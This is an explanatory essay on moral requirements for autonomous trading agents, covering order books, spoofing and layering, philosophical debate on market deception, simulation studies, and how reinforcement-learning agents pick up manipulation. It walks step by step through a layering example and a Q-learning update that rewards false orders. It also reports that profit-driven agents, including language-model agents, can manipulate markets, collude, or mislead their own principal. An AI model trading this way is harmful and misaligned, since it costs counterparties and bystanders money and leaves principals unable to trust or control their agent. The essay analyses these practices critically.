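# Honesty, transparency and non-manipulation as moral requirements on autonomous trading agents

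## Orders, prices and the agents that trade

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that chooses when to buy and sell assets such as shares, currencies or commodities, and sends the orders without a person approving each one. It trades on behalf of a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. The principal can set moral rules for what the agent may trade, such as a ban on shares in arms manufacturers, and for how it may trade. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, call the first set of rules an asset policy and the second a market policy. Neither policy implies the other. An agent may deal scrupulously in tobacco shares, or trick people into selling it shares in wind-farm companies too cheaply.

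Cointe and colleagues define market policy broadly. In their example from Islamic finance, excluding companies that make prohibited goods belongs to asset policy, while preferring to deal with other Islamic agents belongs to market policy. That preference concerns the choice of counterparty (whoever takes the other side of a trade) and has nothing to do with deceit. But they also include honesty, transparency and the avoidance of manipulation in market policy, because autonomous agents brought new harmful practices, such as spoofing and layering. Understanding those practices requires knowing how a modern market turns orders into prices.

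### The order book

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, a public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset, sorted by price. The highest price bid is the best bid, the lowest price asked is the best offer, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader joins the list with a limit order, an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a stated price or better. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order and takes the best price on the other side.

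An incoming order trades against the best price first, and among orders at the same price the oldest has priority. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains that the trade happens at the price of the order that was already waiting. Cointe and colleagues give an example of a partial fill, in which a buyer is bidding for 8 shares and a seller then offers 13 at the same price. Eight shares change hands. The seller's order changes both the best offer and the best bid, because its remaining five shares stay in the book as the new best offer and the best bid falls to the next buyer's price.

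Three kinds of trader use the order book. Hedgers trade to reduce a risk they already carry, like an airline that buys fuel contracts to protect itself against a jump in the oil price. Speculators take on risk because they think they know where a price is going. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, or nearly so, and earn the spread between the two prices. *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets* (Degryse, De Winne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a market maker posts limit orders on one side of the book and, once somebody accepts one, posts on the other side to unwind the position. If the price holds in between, a market maker who buys 1,000 shares at 9.95 can sell them at 10.00 and earn 50.

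The exact commitment in a limit order matters because the value of the shares often changes while the order stands. The poster must trade with anyone who accepts, up to the stated quantity, but is free to cancel the order. Until then, the order in effect gives every other trader a free option. If a trader offers to sell 1,000 shares at 10.00 and news then raises their value to 10.20, anyone who acts before the trader cancels can buy them at 10.00 and gain 200.

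### Why most orders end in cancellation

Traders cancel nearly all the orders they post. *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, counted what happened to orders in company shares in the last quarter of 2013. Full or partial cancellations made up 95.6% of events, and trades made up the other 4.4%. The ratio depended heavily on how close the order was to the best price. There were about 10 cancellations for each trade at the best price, and 79 for orders up to half a percent behind it. These figures are old and leave out the New York Stock Exchange, but *The determinants of limit order cancellations* (Dahlström, Hagströmer and Nordén, 2024) still opens by stating that almost all limit orders are cancelled.

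Traders cancel orders for mostly innocent reasons. *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* describes how ordinary traders cancel to reduce the risk that faster or better-informed traders will pick off an order at a stale price, and the risk that the market will move away and leave the order unfilled. Dahlström and colleagues find that the pattern of cancellations fits a concern with profit better than a concern with going unfilled. Market makers seem to track what each order would earn if it traded, and withdraw it when that figure falls. Citadel Securities argues in *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid-Ask Spreads* (2021) that the freedom to cancel narrows spreads for everybody, since it lets automated traders keep their prices current. The firm is a large market maker with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning seems sound, because a trader who could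 not withdraw a stale price would have to quote a more cautious one.

Market makers also cancel orders because they post duplicates, which makes it harder to write a simple rule. When a share trades on several exchanges, they cannot know which one the next customer will come to, so they post the same order on several and cancel the copies as soon as one trades. Degryse and colleagues found this practice in data on 91 European stocks from May 2013. After a trade, the average participant with orders on several venues cancelled a quantity equal to about 59% of it elsewhere. Such a trader plans from the start to cancel most of what it posts, but it wants one of the orders to trade and must honour all of them if customers arrive everywhere at once. The copies make the market look deeper than it is for slow traders, though Degryse and colleagues estimate that this costs those traders very little.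 A high rate of cancellation is therefore poor evidence of deceit, and even a planned cancellation is not conclusive.

### Why visible orders move prices

Orders move prices partly by plain arithmetic. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*, track a quantity they call order flow imbalance (OFI). It rises when buying interest at the best prices grows or selling interest shrinks, and falls in the opposite cases. A buyer who cancels an order for 500 shares lowers it by 500, exactly as a seller who sold 500 shares to that buyer would. In a simplified book with D shares waiting at every price, the midpoint between best bid and best offer then changes by

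ΔP = OFI / 2D

measured in ticks, the smallest step a price can take. With 5,000 shares at each price, a net withdrawal of 10,000 shares of buying interest empties two levels of bids and lowers the midpoint by one tick.

Real order books are messier, so Cont and colleagues tested the relation on 50 large US stocks over April 2010, in ten-second intervals. On average, order flow imbalance accounted for 65% of the variation in price changes. Some of that is close to circular, because an order that resets the best price counts in both the imbalance and the price change. When they removed such orders for some of the stocks, the share fell to between 35% and 60%, still a lot for a single variable.

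Traders also use the order book to guess the next price. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) shows that, for AstraZeneca shares, the balance between waiting buyers and waiting sellers predicts the price move over the next 50 trades, and that the relationship is nearly linear. *Optimal liquidity-based trading tactics* (2018) finds that traders act on this balance. They post, cancel and take orders at different states of it, and rush to take what is left when one side runs short. A seller who sees many other sell orders has good reason to lower the asking price before the other sellers do, provided those orders are real.

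These measurements concern the queues at the best prices. Orders further back don't count toward Cont and colleagues' imbalance, so any effect they have must come from what other traders infer when they see them and believe they are genuine.

### A layering example

An agent wants to buy 1,000 shares of a stock with a best bid of 9.95 and a best offer of 10.00. Ordinarily, it would buy at the offer and pay 10,000.

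The agent instead posts orders to sell 20,000 shares, split between 10.02 and 10.03, though it does not want to sell. A buyer would have to use up all the cheaper offers, including those at 10.00, before reaching these orders, so the agent runs little risk of having to sell. Other sellers see the large new supply, expect the price to fall, and lower their offers to 9.97. The agent buys its 1,000 shares at that price for 9,970, saving 30, and cancels its sell orders. With the supply gone, offers return to 10.00.

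Whoever sold at 9.97 lost the 30. If the seller was a market maker who now has to buy the shares back at 10.00, the loss appears in its accounts by evening. If it was a pension fund raising cash, it received 30 less than it could have and will probably never find out. Anyone else who sold during the dip also lost money, to buyers who were merely lucky. Thirty is a trivial sum, but the sequence can take seconds, and a program that ran it 200 times a day would collect 6,000.

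Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them, usually to mislead other traders. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the book. Each of the agent's steps looks ordinary on its own. Its sell orders stood 0.2% and 0.3% above the best offer, within the band where the SEC counted 79 cancellations for every trade. Their purpose set them apart, which is why legal definitions of spoofing rely so heavily on intent.

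Layering is one form of market manipulation, which in a working sense covers any order, trade or statement that moves prices or beliefs by giving a false picture of supply, demand or value. The other main forms are these:

- In a wash trade the same party is buyer and seller, so that activity appears where there is none.
- In a pump and dump a trader buys an asset, talks its price up with false or inflated claims, and sells to the people who believed them.
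- In cross-market manipulation a trader buys or sells in one market, often at a loss, to move a price that decides a larger payoff in another, such as an option on the same share.

Trading firms are secretive, so it is hard to say how much spoofing and manipulation their programs already do. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies trading agents, said in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) that outsiders knew firms could automate these practices but not how far they had done so.

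### Three kinds of agent and where they trade

The oldest kind of agent is the scripted algorithm, which follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as selling a block of shares in slices over the afternoon or buying when the price crosses its recent average. Kumar put algorithms at over half of US share trading in 2016. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, which takes its figures at second hand from India's National Stock Exchange, gives them 50% of share turnover there in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011. These counts do not separate scripted programs from ones that learn. If a scripted algorithm layers the book, someone programmed it to, but its failures are more typically accidental. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when, according to Kumar, test software went live by mistake and sent out millions of bad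 orders.

A trading agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to place misleading orders if they are profitable, even if nobody programmed it to do so. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earned the most reward, which for a trading agent is usually some measure of profit. Firms publish little about which of their systems learned this way, so the share of live trading these systems account for is not publicly known.

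Language-model agents are the newest kind and the easiest to count, because companies sell them to the public. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, makes the decisions, and the agent can also read news, write messages and use other software. It can mislead through its orders, as a scripted algorithm can, but it can also make false statements to a counterparty or to its own principal.

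Retail customers got these agents in 2026. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that in May the American broker Robinhood let customers connect their own agents to a separate account, where the agents could buy and sell shares without asking first. In late September it offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a customer picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English, including standing instructions that run overnight. Caps on trade size and a final confirmation are optional. By the September launch, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents under the earlier scheme. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be around 200 for each of those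 accounts, so the figure may well include more than trades. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, may be further along. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a commentary from April 2026, cites reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, are bots, and that AI agents run more than 30% of its wallets. Both figures are second-hand, and "bot" also covers simple scripts. The author's own experience is firmer evidence of how easy it has become to build a trading agent. A hydrologist who had never traded, he used a coding agent to build, in six days, a system that estimates probabilities with a language model and trades around the clock, unsupervised.

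Large institutions are more hesitant. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that major US banks now give agents real jobs, some of them in trading. But the institutional traders in St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, published in November, expect to keep their own jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, a Bloomberg report, suggests a simpler reason for hesitation. In one series of contests, eight leading models each traded US technology stocks with $10,000 in two-week rounds, and only 6 of the 32 results showed a profit. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. Two-week contests reveal little about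 skill, but the large difference in trade counts suggests that an instruction does not settle how an agent will behave.

One exception, described in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, is an exchange-traded fund launched in the summer of 2026 whose in-house agent makes the investment decisions itself. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that finance had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that threatened the system as a whole, but warned that the risk could grow quickly. The CNA commentary quotes that judgement and objects that the committee was looking at regulated firms, whereas hobbyists like its author have no compliance department and report to nobody.

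## Why the way of trading matters morally

A trading agent, whether run by a hobbyist or a bank, can earn money by misleading other traders. This might be wrong for four reasons. The agent, or the person behind it, deceives people. Whoever takes the other side of the trade loses money. False orders distort a price that many others rely on, including people who never deal with the agent. The agent also breaks rules that everyone else expected to hold when they joined the market.

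These grounds often don't apply to the same cases. A false order that fools nobody is still an attempt to deceive, but it harms nobody. An honest sale of a million shares can move the price enough to cost other traders far more than most tricks do. So it matters which ground makes a practice wrong, particularly for anyone writing rules for a machine. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to spoofing, which let the layering agent buy at 9.97 instead of 10.00.

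### Bluffing in poker and in business

The case for tolerating spoofing starts with Albert Carr's 1968 argument in the *Harvard Business Review* that business is like poker. Carr held that business has its own ethics, distinct from the ethics of private life, and that people in business may bluff as long as they obey the law. Hersch, in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof* (2020), objects that this reduces morality to law. On Carr's view, spoofing in American markets was acceptable until Congress explicitly banned it in 2010 and wrong afterwards, though nothing about the act or its victims had changed.

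Later philosophers asked what makes bluffing acceptable in poker and whether the same is true of business. For Thomas Carson, as Hersch summarises him, it depends on whether a speaker warrants the truth of a statement, which roughly means vouching for it. Poker players don't warrant what they say. Neither do "hardened" negotiators when they name the lowest price they would accept, because both sides understand that such figures are bluffs. But negotiators do warrant the truth of what they say when they tell a buyer that someone else has made an offer. A seller who would take 450 may therefore claim that 500 is her minimum, but may not invent a rival bid of 500.

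Fritz Allhoff argued in 2003 that bluffing is permissible in poker because the players endorse it, and that it is permissible in business for the same reason. Carson replied that many people in business plainly do not endorse it.

Hersch chose spoofing because it is the best case for the analogy with poker. Online poker players and electronic traders cannot see or speak to one another, and can judge each other only by the size of their bets or orders. If the analogy fails to excuse deception here, it is unlikely to excuse a misleading sales pitch. He thinks Carson's defence does not apply to markets because traders make no claims whose truth they could warrant, and Allhoff's does not because not all traders endorse being fooled.

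The point about claims is less decisive than Hersch suggests. A trader who places an order asserts nothing but is bound by it until it is cancelled, and a spoofer honours that commitment. If traders vouch for nothing else when they place an order, the spoofer has broken no warrant and Carson's defence of bluffing still applies. Much of the later dispute is about whether they also vouch that they want the deal, in which case every spoofed order breaks a warrant.

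### Consent and the invisible hand

Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, accept that deceiving people is normally wrong but argue that markets are an exception. They say that all deception in high-frequency trading, where algorithms hold assets very briefly, often for seconds, is "interpretive". In their view, an order is only data, and a program that misreads one has drawn a conclusion from too little evidence, a risk its designers accepted in the hope of profit.

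Cooper and colleagues describe a case in which nobody means to mislead. One program posts an order to exploit a price difference and withdraws it when the difference disappears. A second program has already tried to accept the order, but the order is gone. The second program acted on a false conclusion, like a spoofer's victim, though the first program's owner did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues add that a spoofer is gambling, since somebody with a faster computer may accept the order before the spoofer can cancel it.

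Krawczyk (2025), in *Why Spoofing Should Not Be Deregulated and Permitted in Financial Markets*, argues that people can deceive with true statements and with signals that aren't statements. A spoofer chooses an order's size, its side of the book and often its timing to make other traders as likely as possible to draw a false conclusion. This seems right. Traders who innocently cancel orders can mislead others by accident, but that doesn't excuse those who do it on purpose.

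Cooper and colleagues then give three reasons for treating deceptive orders as bluffs. One is that if the official rules allow deception, ordinary investors have consented to the risk of it, just as a poker player accepts the risk of being bluffed. These investors enter the market freely, know more about high-frequency trading every year, and can stay out on any day they dislike the rules.

Hersch replies that taking part in a market is not consenting to deception in it. Someone who moves to a high-crime neighbourhood because it is the only affordable place near work has not agreed to be robbed, and may well lobby the police or buy a dog. Traders who need a market can likewise put up with deception while pressing for a ban. Novices may not know that some of the orders they see are spoofs. Hersch also points out that the argument would excuse too much. Cooper and colleagues compare dark pools,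 trading venues whose orders outsiders cannot see, to a marked deck of cards, and condemn traders who use them to mislead the public market. Yet traders know that dark pools exist and still take part, so the argument would excuse that conduct as well.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that consent also covers only deception that the official rules permit. Many jurisdictions now ban spoofing. A trader who spoofs there can't appeal to the other traders' consent, because the rules they accepted include the ban. Even before the bans, spoofing had little support in the customs of the trade. Cooper and colleagues mention in a footnote that on the old trading floors, anyone who tried to take back an offer had to stand by it or leave the exchange.

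Cooper and colleagues' appeal to the invisible hand is more ambitious. Firms whose algorithms are easy to fool lose money and must improve them or close. Cooper and colleagues call this process quality arbitrage, and expect it to produce a market that handles information better and breaks down less often. They argue that a ban on spoofing would protect firms with easily fooled algorithms. It would also catch innocent firms, since intent is hard to see from outside, and a firm accused of spoofing might plead guilty rather than reveal a valuable strategy in its defence.

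They raise the objection that burglars also force people to buy better locks, yet nobody legalises burglary for that reason. They answer that competition among high-frequency traders, unlike burglary, makes markets better overall. Hersch thinks this compares the wrong things. Nobody excuses hackers because computer programming benefits society, and high-frequency trading could likewise be valuable while the spoofing within it does damage.

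Hersch's own argument is based on the purpose of markets. Futures markets, where people agree today on a price for later delivery, let hedgers get rid of risk. Hedgers could in principle trade only with each other, but they would often wait a long time for somebody with the opposite need. Speculators shorten the wait by taking the other side of the trade. They rely on the order book to judge prices, so when spoofing makes the book less reliable, they provide this service less well, which leaves hedgers worse off. Bluffing in poker, by contrast, harms nobody outside the game, even if players stop believing each other's raises.

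Markets do differ from poker in this way, but the argument makes the verdict on spoofing depend on its actual effects. If spoofing turned out to improve markets, their economic purpose would count in its favour. Neither side measured these effects. Hersch reasons from how markets work, and Cooper and colleagues concede that the net benefit of protecting gullible algorithms is an empirical question and that they lack the evidence to answer it firmly.

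### Hiding an order and faking one

The third reason Cooper and colleagues give is parity between fast and slow traders, since slow traders deceive too. A fund that wants 100,000 shares would push the price up by showing its whole order, so it feeds the order to the market in small pieces over several hours, a practice called iceberging in this debate. No one treats iceberging as misconduct, and Cooper and colleagues argue that regulators effectively require it, because brokers must seek the best execution for their clients. If deception as such were the problem, iceberging would have to be banned too. Banning only spoofing favors slow traders over fast ones.

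Hersch answers with two distinctions from earlier work on deception in negotiation. The full size of the fund's order is private information that the fund may keep to itself, and splitting the order is defensive deception because it protects that information. The quantities displayed in the order book are public, and a spoofer who distorts them to profit at other people's expense is engaging in offensive deception. Hersch allows that iceberging might also be wrong, in which case parity would be a reason to condemn both practices rather than excuse both.

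Kasim Khorasanee rejects this use of the distinctions in a defence of spoofing, which Krawczyk describes in order to rebut. Khorasanee argues that a spoofed order is real because anyone may accept it, and it then binds the spoofer. The order book therefore lists only genuine offers, and the falsehood lies in what other traders guess about the reasons behind them. Traders don't owe one another an explanation of those reasons. On this view, spoofing and iceberging are both defensive ways to keep a trader's intentions private.

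Khorasanee adds that hedgers would gain if spoofing were legal. High-frequency programs look for signs of a large order, trade ahead of it, and leave the hedger with a worse price. If any large order might be a spoof, these programs would have to react more cautiously, and hedgers could trade with less fear of revealing their intentions. He considers this a fairer division of market power, since hedgers are the reason futures markets deserve protection.

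Khorasanee is right that the order book remains an accurate list of binding offers, but "defensive" is the wrong word for what most spoofers do. When the fund shows 1,000 of its 100,000 shares, a trader can correctly infer that somebody is buying, though not how much. Traders who saw the layering agent's 20,000 shares for sale and inferred that somebody was selling were wrong, because the agent was trying to buy.

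Iceberging also differs from layering in the price it gets. At best, the fund pays what it would have paid if nobody had discovered its plans. The layering agent could have bought its 1,000 shares at 10.00 without revealing anything that mattered, but it spoofed to get them for less, at someone else's expense. Khorasanee's argument works better for a hedger who posts false orders only to offset the effect of being noticed, if such restraint is possible.

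Krawczyk argues against even that case, using Carson's principle of self-defence, which holds that an ordinarily wrong act may be excusable if it is necessary to protect oneself from harm that others cause by breaking moral rules. Krawczyk argues that spoofing is not necessary, because a hedger can split a large order into pieces of random size and send them at random times, making the order hard for pattern-seeking programs to detect. Krawczyk also argues that anticipating an order breaks no moral rule, because the programs infer it from public data and can be wrong.

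The claim about necessity is doubtful, since randomly splitting a large order presumably hides it imperfectly. The other claim weakens Khorasanee's case more. If anticipating someone's order is fair, then having one's order anticipated is an ordinary cost of trading, and nobody may deceive others just to avoid it.

Krawczyk's last objection is that spoofing can harm bystanders. An investor compares three shares that yield dividends of 5%, 4.85% and 4.75% a year, and plans to buy the first. Nothing changes overnight, but in the morning a spoofer drives that share's price up by 5%, which cuts its yield to about 4.76%. She buys the second share instead. By evening the first is back at its old price, and on an investment of 10,000 she will earn about 15 a year less than she would have. The case is somewhat artificial, because a 5% rise that lasts for hours is far bigger than the brief dip in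 the layering example. But the reasoning is sound, since a spoof aimed at people who try to anticipate others' orders can also lower the returns of people who never tried to.

### Does spoofing make markets worse?

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, tested the effect of spoofing in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value fluctuates around a fixed average. Either 28 or 65 traders arrive at random times, each with a noisy estimate of that value and private reasons for wanting more or less of the asset, and each posts an order for one unit. Some traders ignore the order book. Others use it to estimate, from the recent successes and failures of orders, how likely an order at each price is to be filled.

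Wang and Wellman built nine environments that differ in how much the true value fluctuates and how noisy the traders' estimates of it are. They ran each combination of strategies 20,000 times, then looked for approximate equilibria, which are mixes of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. Without a spoofer, some traders read the order book in 16 of the 18 settings. These traders generally brought prices closer to the true value and raised the total gains from trade (surplus).

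The spoofer then kept a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid, in markets where the queue on one side averaged only 12 or 30 units. Prices rose wherever traders read the order book, and rose more in the smaller market. The traders who read the book lost more than the others gained, so total surplus fell, and prices moved further from the true value.

Spoofing was profitable, but not hugely. Wang and Wellman compared a trader that bought low and sold high with one that also spoofed in between:

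| Traders in the market | Average profit without spoofing | Average profit with spoofing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 201.8 | 206.1 | about 2% |
| 65 | 46.3 | 50.5 | about 9% |

Wang and Wellman also let the other traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, which comes close to a test of quality arbitrage. Fewer traders used the order book, but some still did in most settings because it remained useful on average. Surplus was generally lower than in a market without spoofing, though the effect was ambiguous in two settings of the larger market, where estimates were noisiest.

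This counts against Cooper and colleagues because the vulnerable traders mostly stayed, and those who stopped using the order book abandoned the strategy that had made prices more accurate. But the traders could choose from only eleven strategies, none of them designed to resist spoofing. Wang and Wellman report early signs that traders who read the order book are harder to fool if they give more weight to recent orders, so longer competition might still produce the improvement that Cooper and colleagues expect.

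*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows with a mathematical model that spoofing can still work when everybody knows about it. In the model, an asset is worth either +1 or −1, with equal chances. Traders meet a market maker one at a time, and some of them know the true value. Some traders withdraw their orders for innocent reasons. Others can visit twice in a row, and spoof by placing an order, cancelling it, and then trading the opposite way. The market maker knows all this but cannot tell which cancellations are innocent.

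A spoofer can get a better price even from a market maker who expects spoofing. Suppose an asset is worth either +1 or −1, and a fifth of all traders know which. A tenth of traders are repeat visitors who all spoof, and the other nine-tenths are honest but have to cancel half the time. The market maker, who must break even, charges 0.20 to somebody who simply buys. In 2,000 pairs of visits, a cancelled sell order precedes a completed purchase about 208 times. In 108 of these cases, two unconnected honest traders happened to come one after the other, and the asset is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The other 100 cases are spoofers, and the asset is worth +1 in 60 of them and −1 in 40. Overall, it is worth +1 in 114 cases and −1 in 94, an average of about 0.10. The market maker therefore charges these buyers, including the spoofers, half the ordinary price.

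The discount depends on honest traders also cancelling orders. If they never did, the market maker would learn from a cancelled order only that a spoofer was there, and the price would not move. In the model, spoofing increases as honest traders cancel more, so market makers' ordinary cancellations help hide spoofing. Spoofing also makes prices in the model more volatile and slower to reflect the true value, and it widens the spread.

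The wider spread raises costs for Khorasanee's hedgers, who pay it whenever they need to trade at once. This does not refute him outright, because he expects the benefit to come from frustrating fast traders who jump ahead of large orders, and the model contains no such traders.

Both models also leave out the spoofer's main risk, which is that someone will accept a spoofed order before the spoofer can cancel it. Wang and Wellman's spoofer reacts infinitely fast, and Williams and Skrzypacz's traders can always cancel in time, so both models make spoofing look safer than it is.

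There is little evidence about spoofing from real markets. Hersch cites a study of the Korean exchange in which 0.81% of orders fitted a definition of spoofing based on their size, price and later withdrawal. Williams and Skrzypacz cite a study of Taiwanese futures in which spreads and volatility tended to rise after spoofing, though it could not establish that spoofing was the cause. All of this suggests that spoofing does harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. Defenders of spoofing have so far replied with predictions rather than measurements.

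### Is speed morally neutral?

James Angel and Douglas McCabe argued in 2013 that the fairness of high-frequency trading depends on what traders do with their speed, not on the speed. Cooper and colleagues follow them, as does Krawczyk. On this view, a wash trade is wrong at any speed, and so is front running, in which a broker uses knowledge of a client's order to trade ahead of it. Buying a share because public data suggest its price will rise is acceptable, however fast the trade is made.

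Critics say that this overlooks trading that profits only from speed. Suppose a pension fund sends orders for 100,000 shares at around 20.00 to four exchanges. A fast trader sees the first order arrive, reaches the other three exchanges before the fund does, buys 60,000 shares at 20.00 and sells them to the fund at 20.01, making 600. The trader has not lied or used secret information. But ordinary arbitrage is useful because it connects prices that would otherwise stay apart, and here the fund's own buying would have pushed the price up moments later anyway. Firms spend heavily on cables and computers to make that happen a fraction of a second sooner, which the critics consider mostly waste.

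Cooper and colleagues cite several studies that credit high-frequency trading in general with lower trading costs and less volatile prices, so the waste may bring some benefit. Even if it doesn't, it is odd to accuse a single trader of wastefulness, since being quick wrongs nobody in particular. Waste is a better reason to redesign a market than to blame its traders.

Speed is harder to call neutral when it is combined with spoofing. A poker player facing a bluff has as much time as anyone else to call it, but a trader can trade against a spoofed order only by reacting before the spoofer cancels. If the spoofer is fast, almost no one can do that except a few firms with even faster machines, and to a slower trader the order is hardly an offer at all. Cooper and colleagues distinguish spoofing from playing with a marked deck on the grounds that others can respond, but this distinction weakens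 as the spoofer gets faster.

High speed also makes new kinds of misconduct possible. In quote stuffing, a trader sends thousands of orders and cancellations a second to clog an exchange's systems and delay rivals. Even Cooper and colleagues would ban this, because it prevents other traders from adding what they know to the price. Angel and McCabe may well be right that being fast wrongs nobody, but speed can leave other traders no time to respond to an order they could otherwise have answered.

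### When the trader has no intentions

Most of this debate assumes a trader who means something by an order. Cooper and colleagues avoid crediting algorithms with beliefs, and take the debate to treat an algorithm's actions as the conduct of the people who designed, started or oversee it. That works for a scripted algorithm, where the deceiver is whoever programmed it.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may mislead other traders without anyone having intended it to. Its designers asked only for profit, and the agent may have no representation of what other traders believe. A language-model agent is a harder case because it may write out a plan to mislead before acting on it, whether or not it has anything that should be called an intention.

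The charge of deception is much weaker against an agent that merely learnt what is profitable. People can mislead without meaning to. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a poker player who smiles at a useless jack because it reminds him of his son, and whose opponents think he has drawn the card he needed. Nobody would blame him. Others still have a reason to prevent unintended deception, but they have a reason to blame the agent's owner only if the owner could have foreseen it.

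Khorasanee's defence is also weaker here, because only someone who has intentions can have a right to keep them private. The principal may have plans worth protecting, such as a large purchase, but a principal who did not know about the false orders was not using them to protect those plans.

The argument that manipulation is wrong because it breaks the market's rules still applies in part to autonomous agents. The law defines spoofing by intent, so one could argue that an agent without intentions can't commit it, however courts end up proving intent. But the principal chose to enter the market and benefits when others follow its rules, so it seems fair to expect the principal to make sure its agent follows them too, whether or not the agent has intentions.

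Harm to counterparties and to prices does not depend on intention. Wang and Wellman's spoofer is a short list of instructions, yet traders who read the order book still lost money to it. A pension fund that sells at 9.97 instead of 10.00 loses the same amount whether the other trader meant to deceive it or was a program that had found a profitable strategy by chance.

Harm alone is too broad a test, however, because an honest sale of a million shares also moves the price against other people. Layering differs because its profit depends on others getting something wrong. If every trader had known that the 20,000 shares were not for sale, the layering agent would have paid 10.00 and its sell orders would have been pointless. A market maker who posts the same order on several exchanges would still earn the spread if everyone knew about the copies. This test requires judging only what the agent's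 orders would have earned if nobody had misread them, not what the agent intended.

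## What trading agents do when they are told only to make money

In several simulated markets where researchers let agents work out for themselves how to trade, the most profitable behaviour turned out to be manipulation or collusion. An agent can cause other traders' mistakes and profit from them without intending to cause them. Its principal might expect this to be rare, because making money is a lawful goal and most ways of doing it in a market are honest, but the simulations suggest that this expectation may not be safe.

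### From finding price gaps to creating them

Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, used arbitrage to describe how far a profit-seeking agent might go. Arbitrage means taking advantage of a difference in price between markets for the same asset. If a share costs 10.00 on one exchange and somebody will pay 10.04 for it on another, a program can buy 1,000 shares on the first, sell them on the second, and earn 40 before costs. Wellman imagined a general arbitrage program and sorted its possible behaviour into four levels, from the least aggressive to the most:

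1. It searches passively for price gaps that already exist.
2. It widens gaps by setting off price movements on purpose, for instance by spoofing.
3. It creates new gaps, by inventing financial instruments or by deliberately fragmenting a market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

Wellman illustrates the second level with futures trader Michael Coscia's program. The program placed an order to buy 17 contracts at 115.86, then offered 261 contracts for sale at slightly higher prices. It bought the 17 contracts within a quarter of a second and cancelled the sell orders almost at once. It then did the same in reverse, placing orders to buy 309 contracts and selling the 17 at 115.88. The whole sequence took about 0.6 seconds.

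Somebody had to design that program, and in 2016 Wellman still listed it as an open question whether software could learn such strategies by itself. He and Uday Rajan developed the argument in a 2017 article, *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge write that regulators already struggle to separate legitimate innovation from manipulation, and that autonomous agents make this harder because their behaviour is hard to predict and may not count as intentional.

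The goal of making money does not separate Wellman's first level from his second, because an agent can profit as much from a price gap it caused as from one it found. The instructions that researchers give such agents do not separate the two levels either. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), the prompt for a language-model trader explains how the market works and includes the line "Your goal is to maximize your total profit over all periods," but it contains no rule about how to trade.

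### How Q-learning works

Several of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Itay Goldstein, a financial economist at the Wharton School, describes it in words in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for every pair of a state (the situation in the market) and an action. The Q-value estimates how much the agent will earn if it takes that action in that state. After each action, the agent updates the estimate:

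new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The number α sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another at random. This exploration becomes less frequent as training goes on.

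Suppose the layering agent can resell its 1,000 shares for 10.02 each. Buying them at the offer of 10.00 earns 20, so that action has a Q-value of 20. Posting 20,000 shares for sale earns nothing by itself. On earlier attempts nobody reacted and the agent bought at 10.00 one step later, which left this action with a Q-value of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The agent now tries it again at random, and this time other sellers cut their offers to 9.97, where buying earns 50. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new Q-value is

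0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 20.7

That is more than 20, so from now on the agent will usually post the false orders before it buys. If sellers keep reacting, the value will climb towards 45.

The update contains profits and market states but no record of why the price fell, so the agent would learn in the same way to wait for a price that falls on its own.

### When spoofing is one of the options

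*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants an investment to grow quickly in a rising market. The trader holds two kinds of futures contract, and each combination of holdings is a square on a grid of two rows and three columns. Buying or selling a contract moves the trader to a neighbouring square. The target is a corner square, and an obstacle on another square represents a contract that is hard to buy at that moment. Every honest trade has a spoofing version that can move the obstacle out of the way. Honest and spoofing trades both cost 1.

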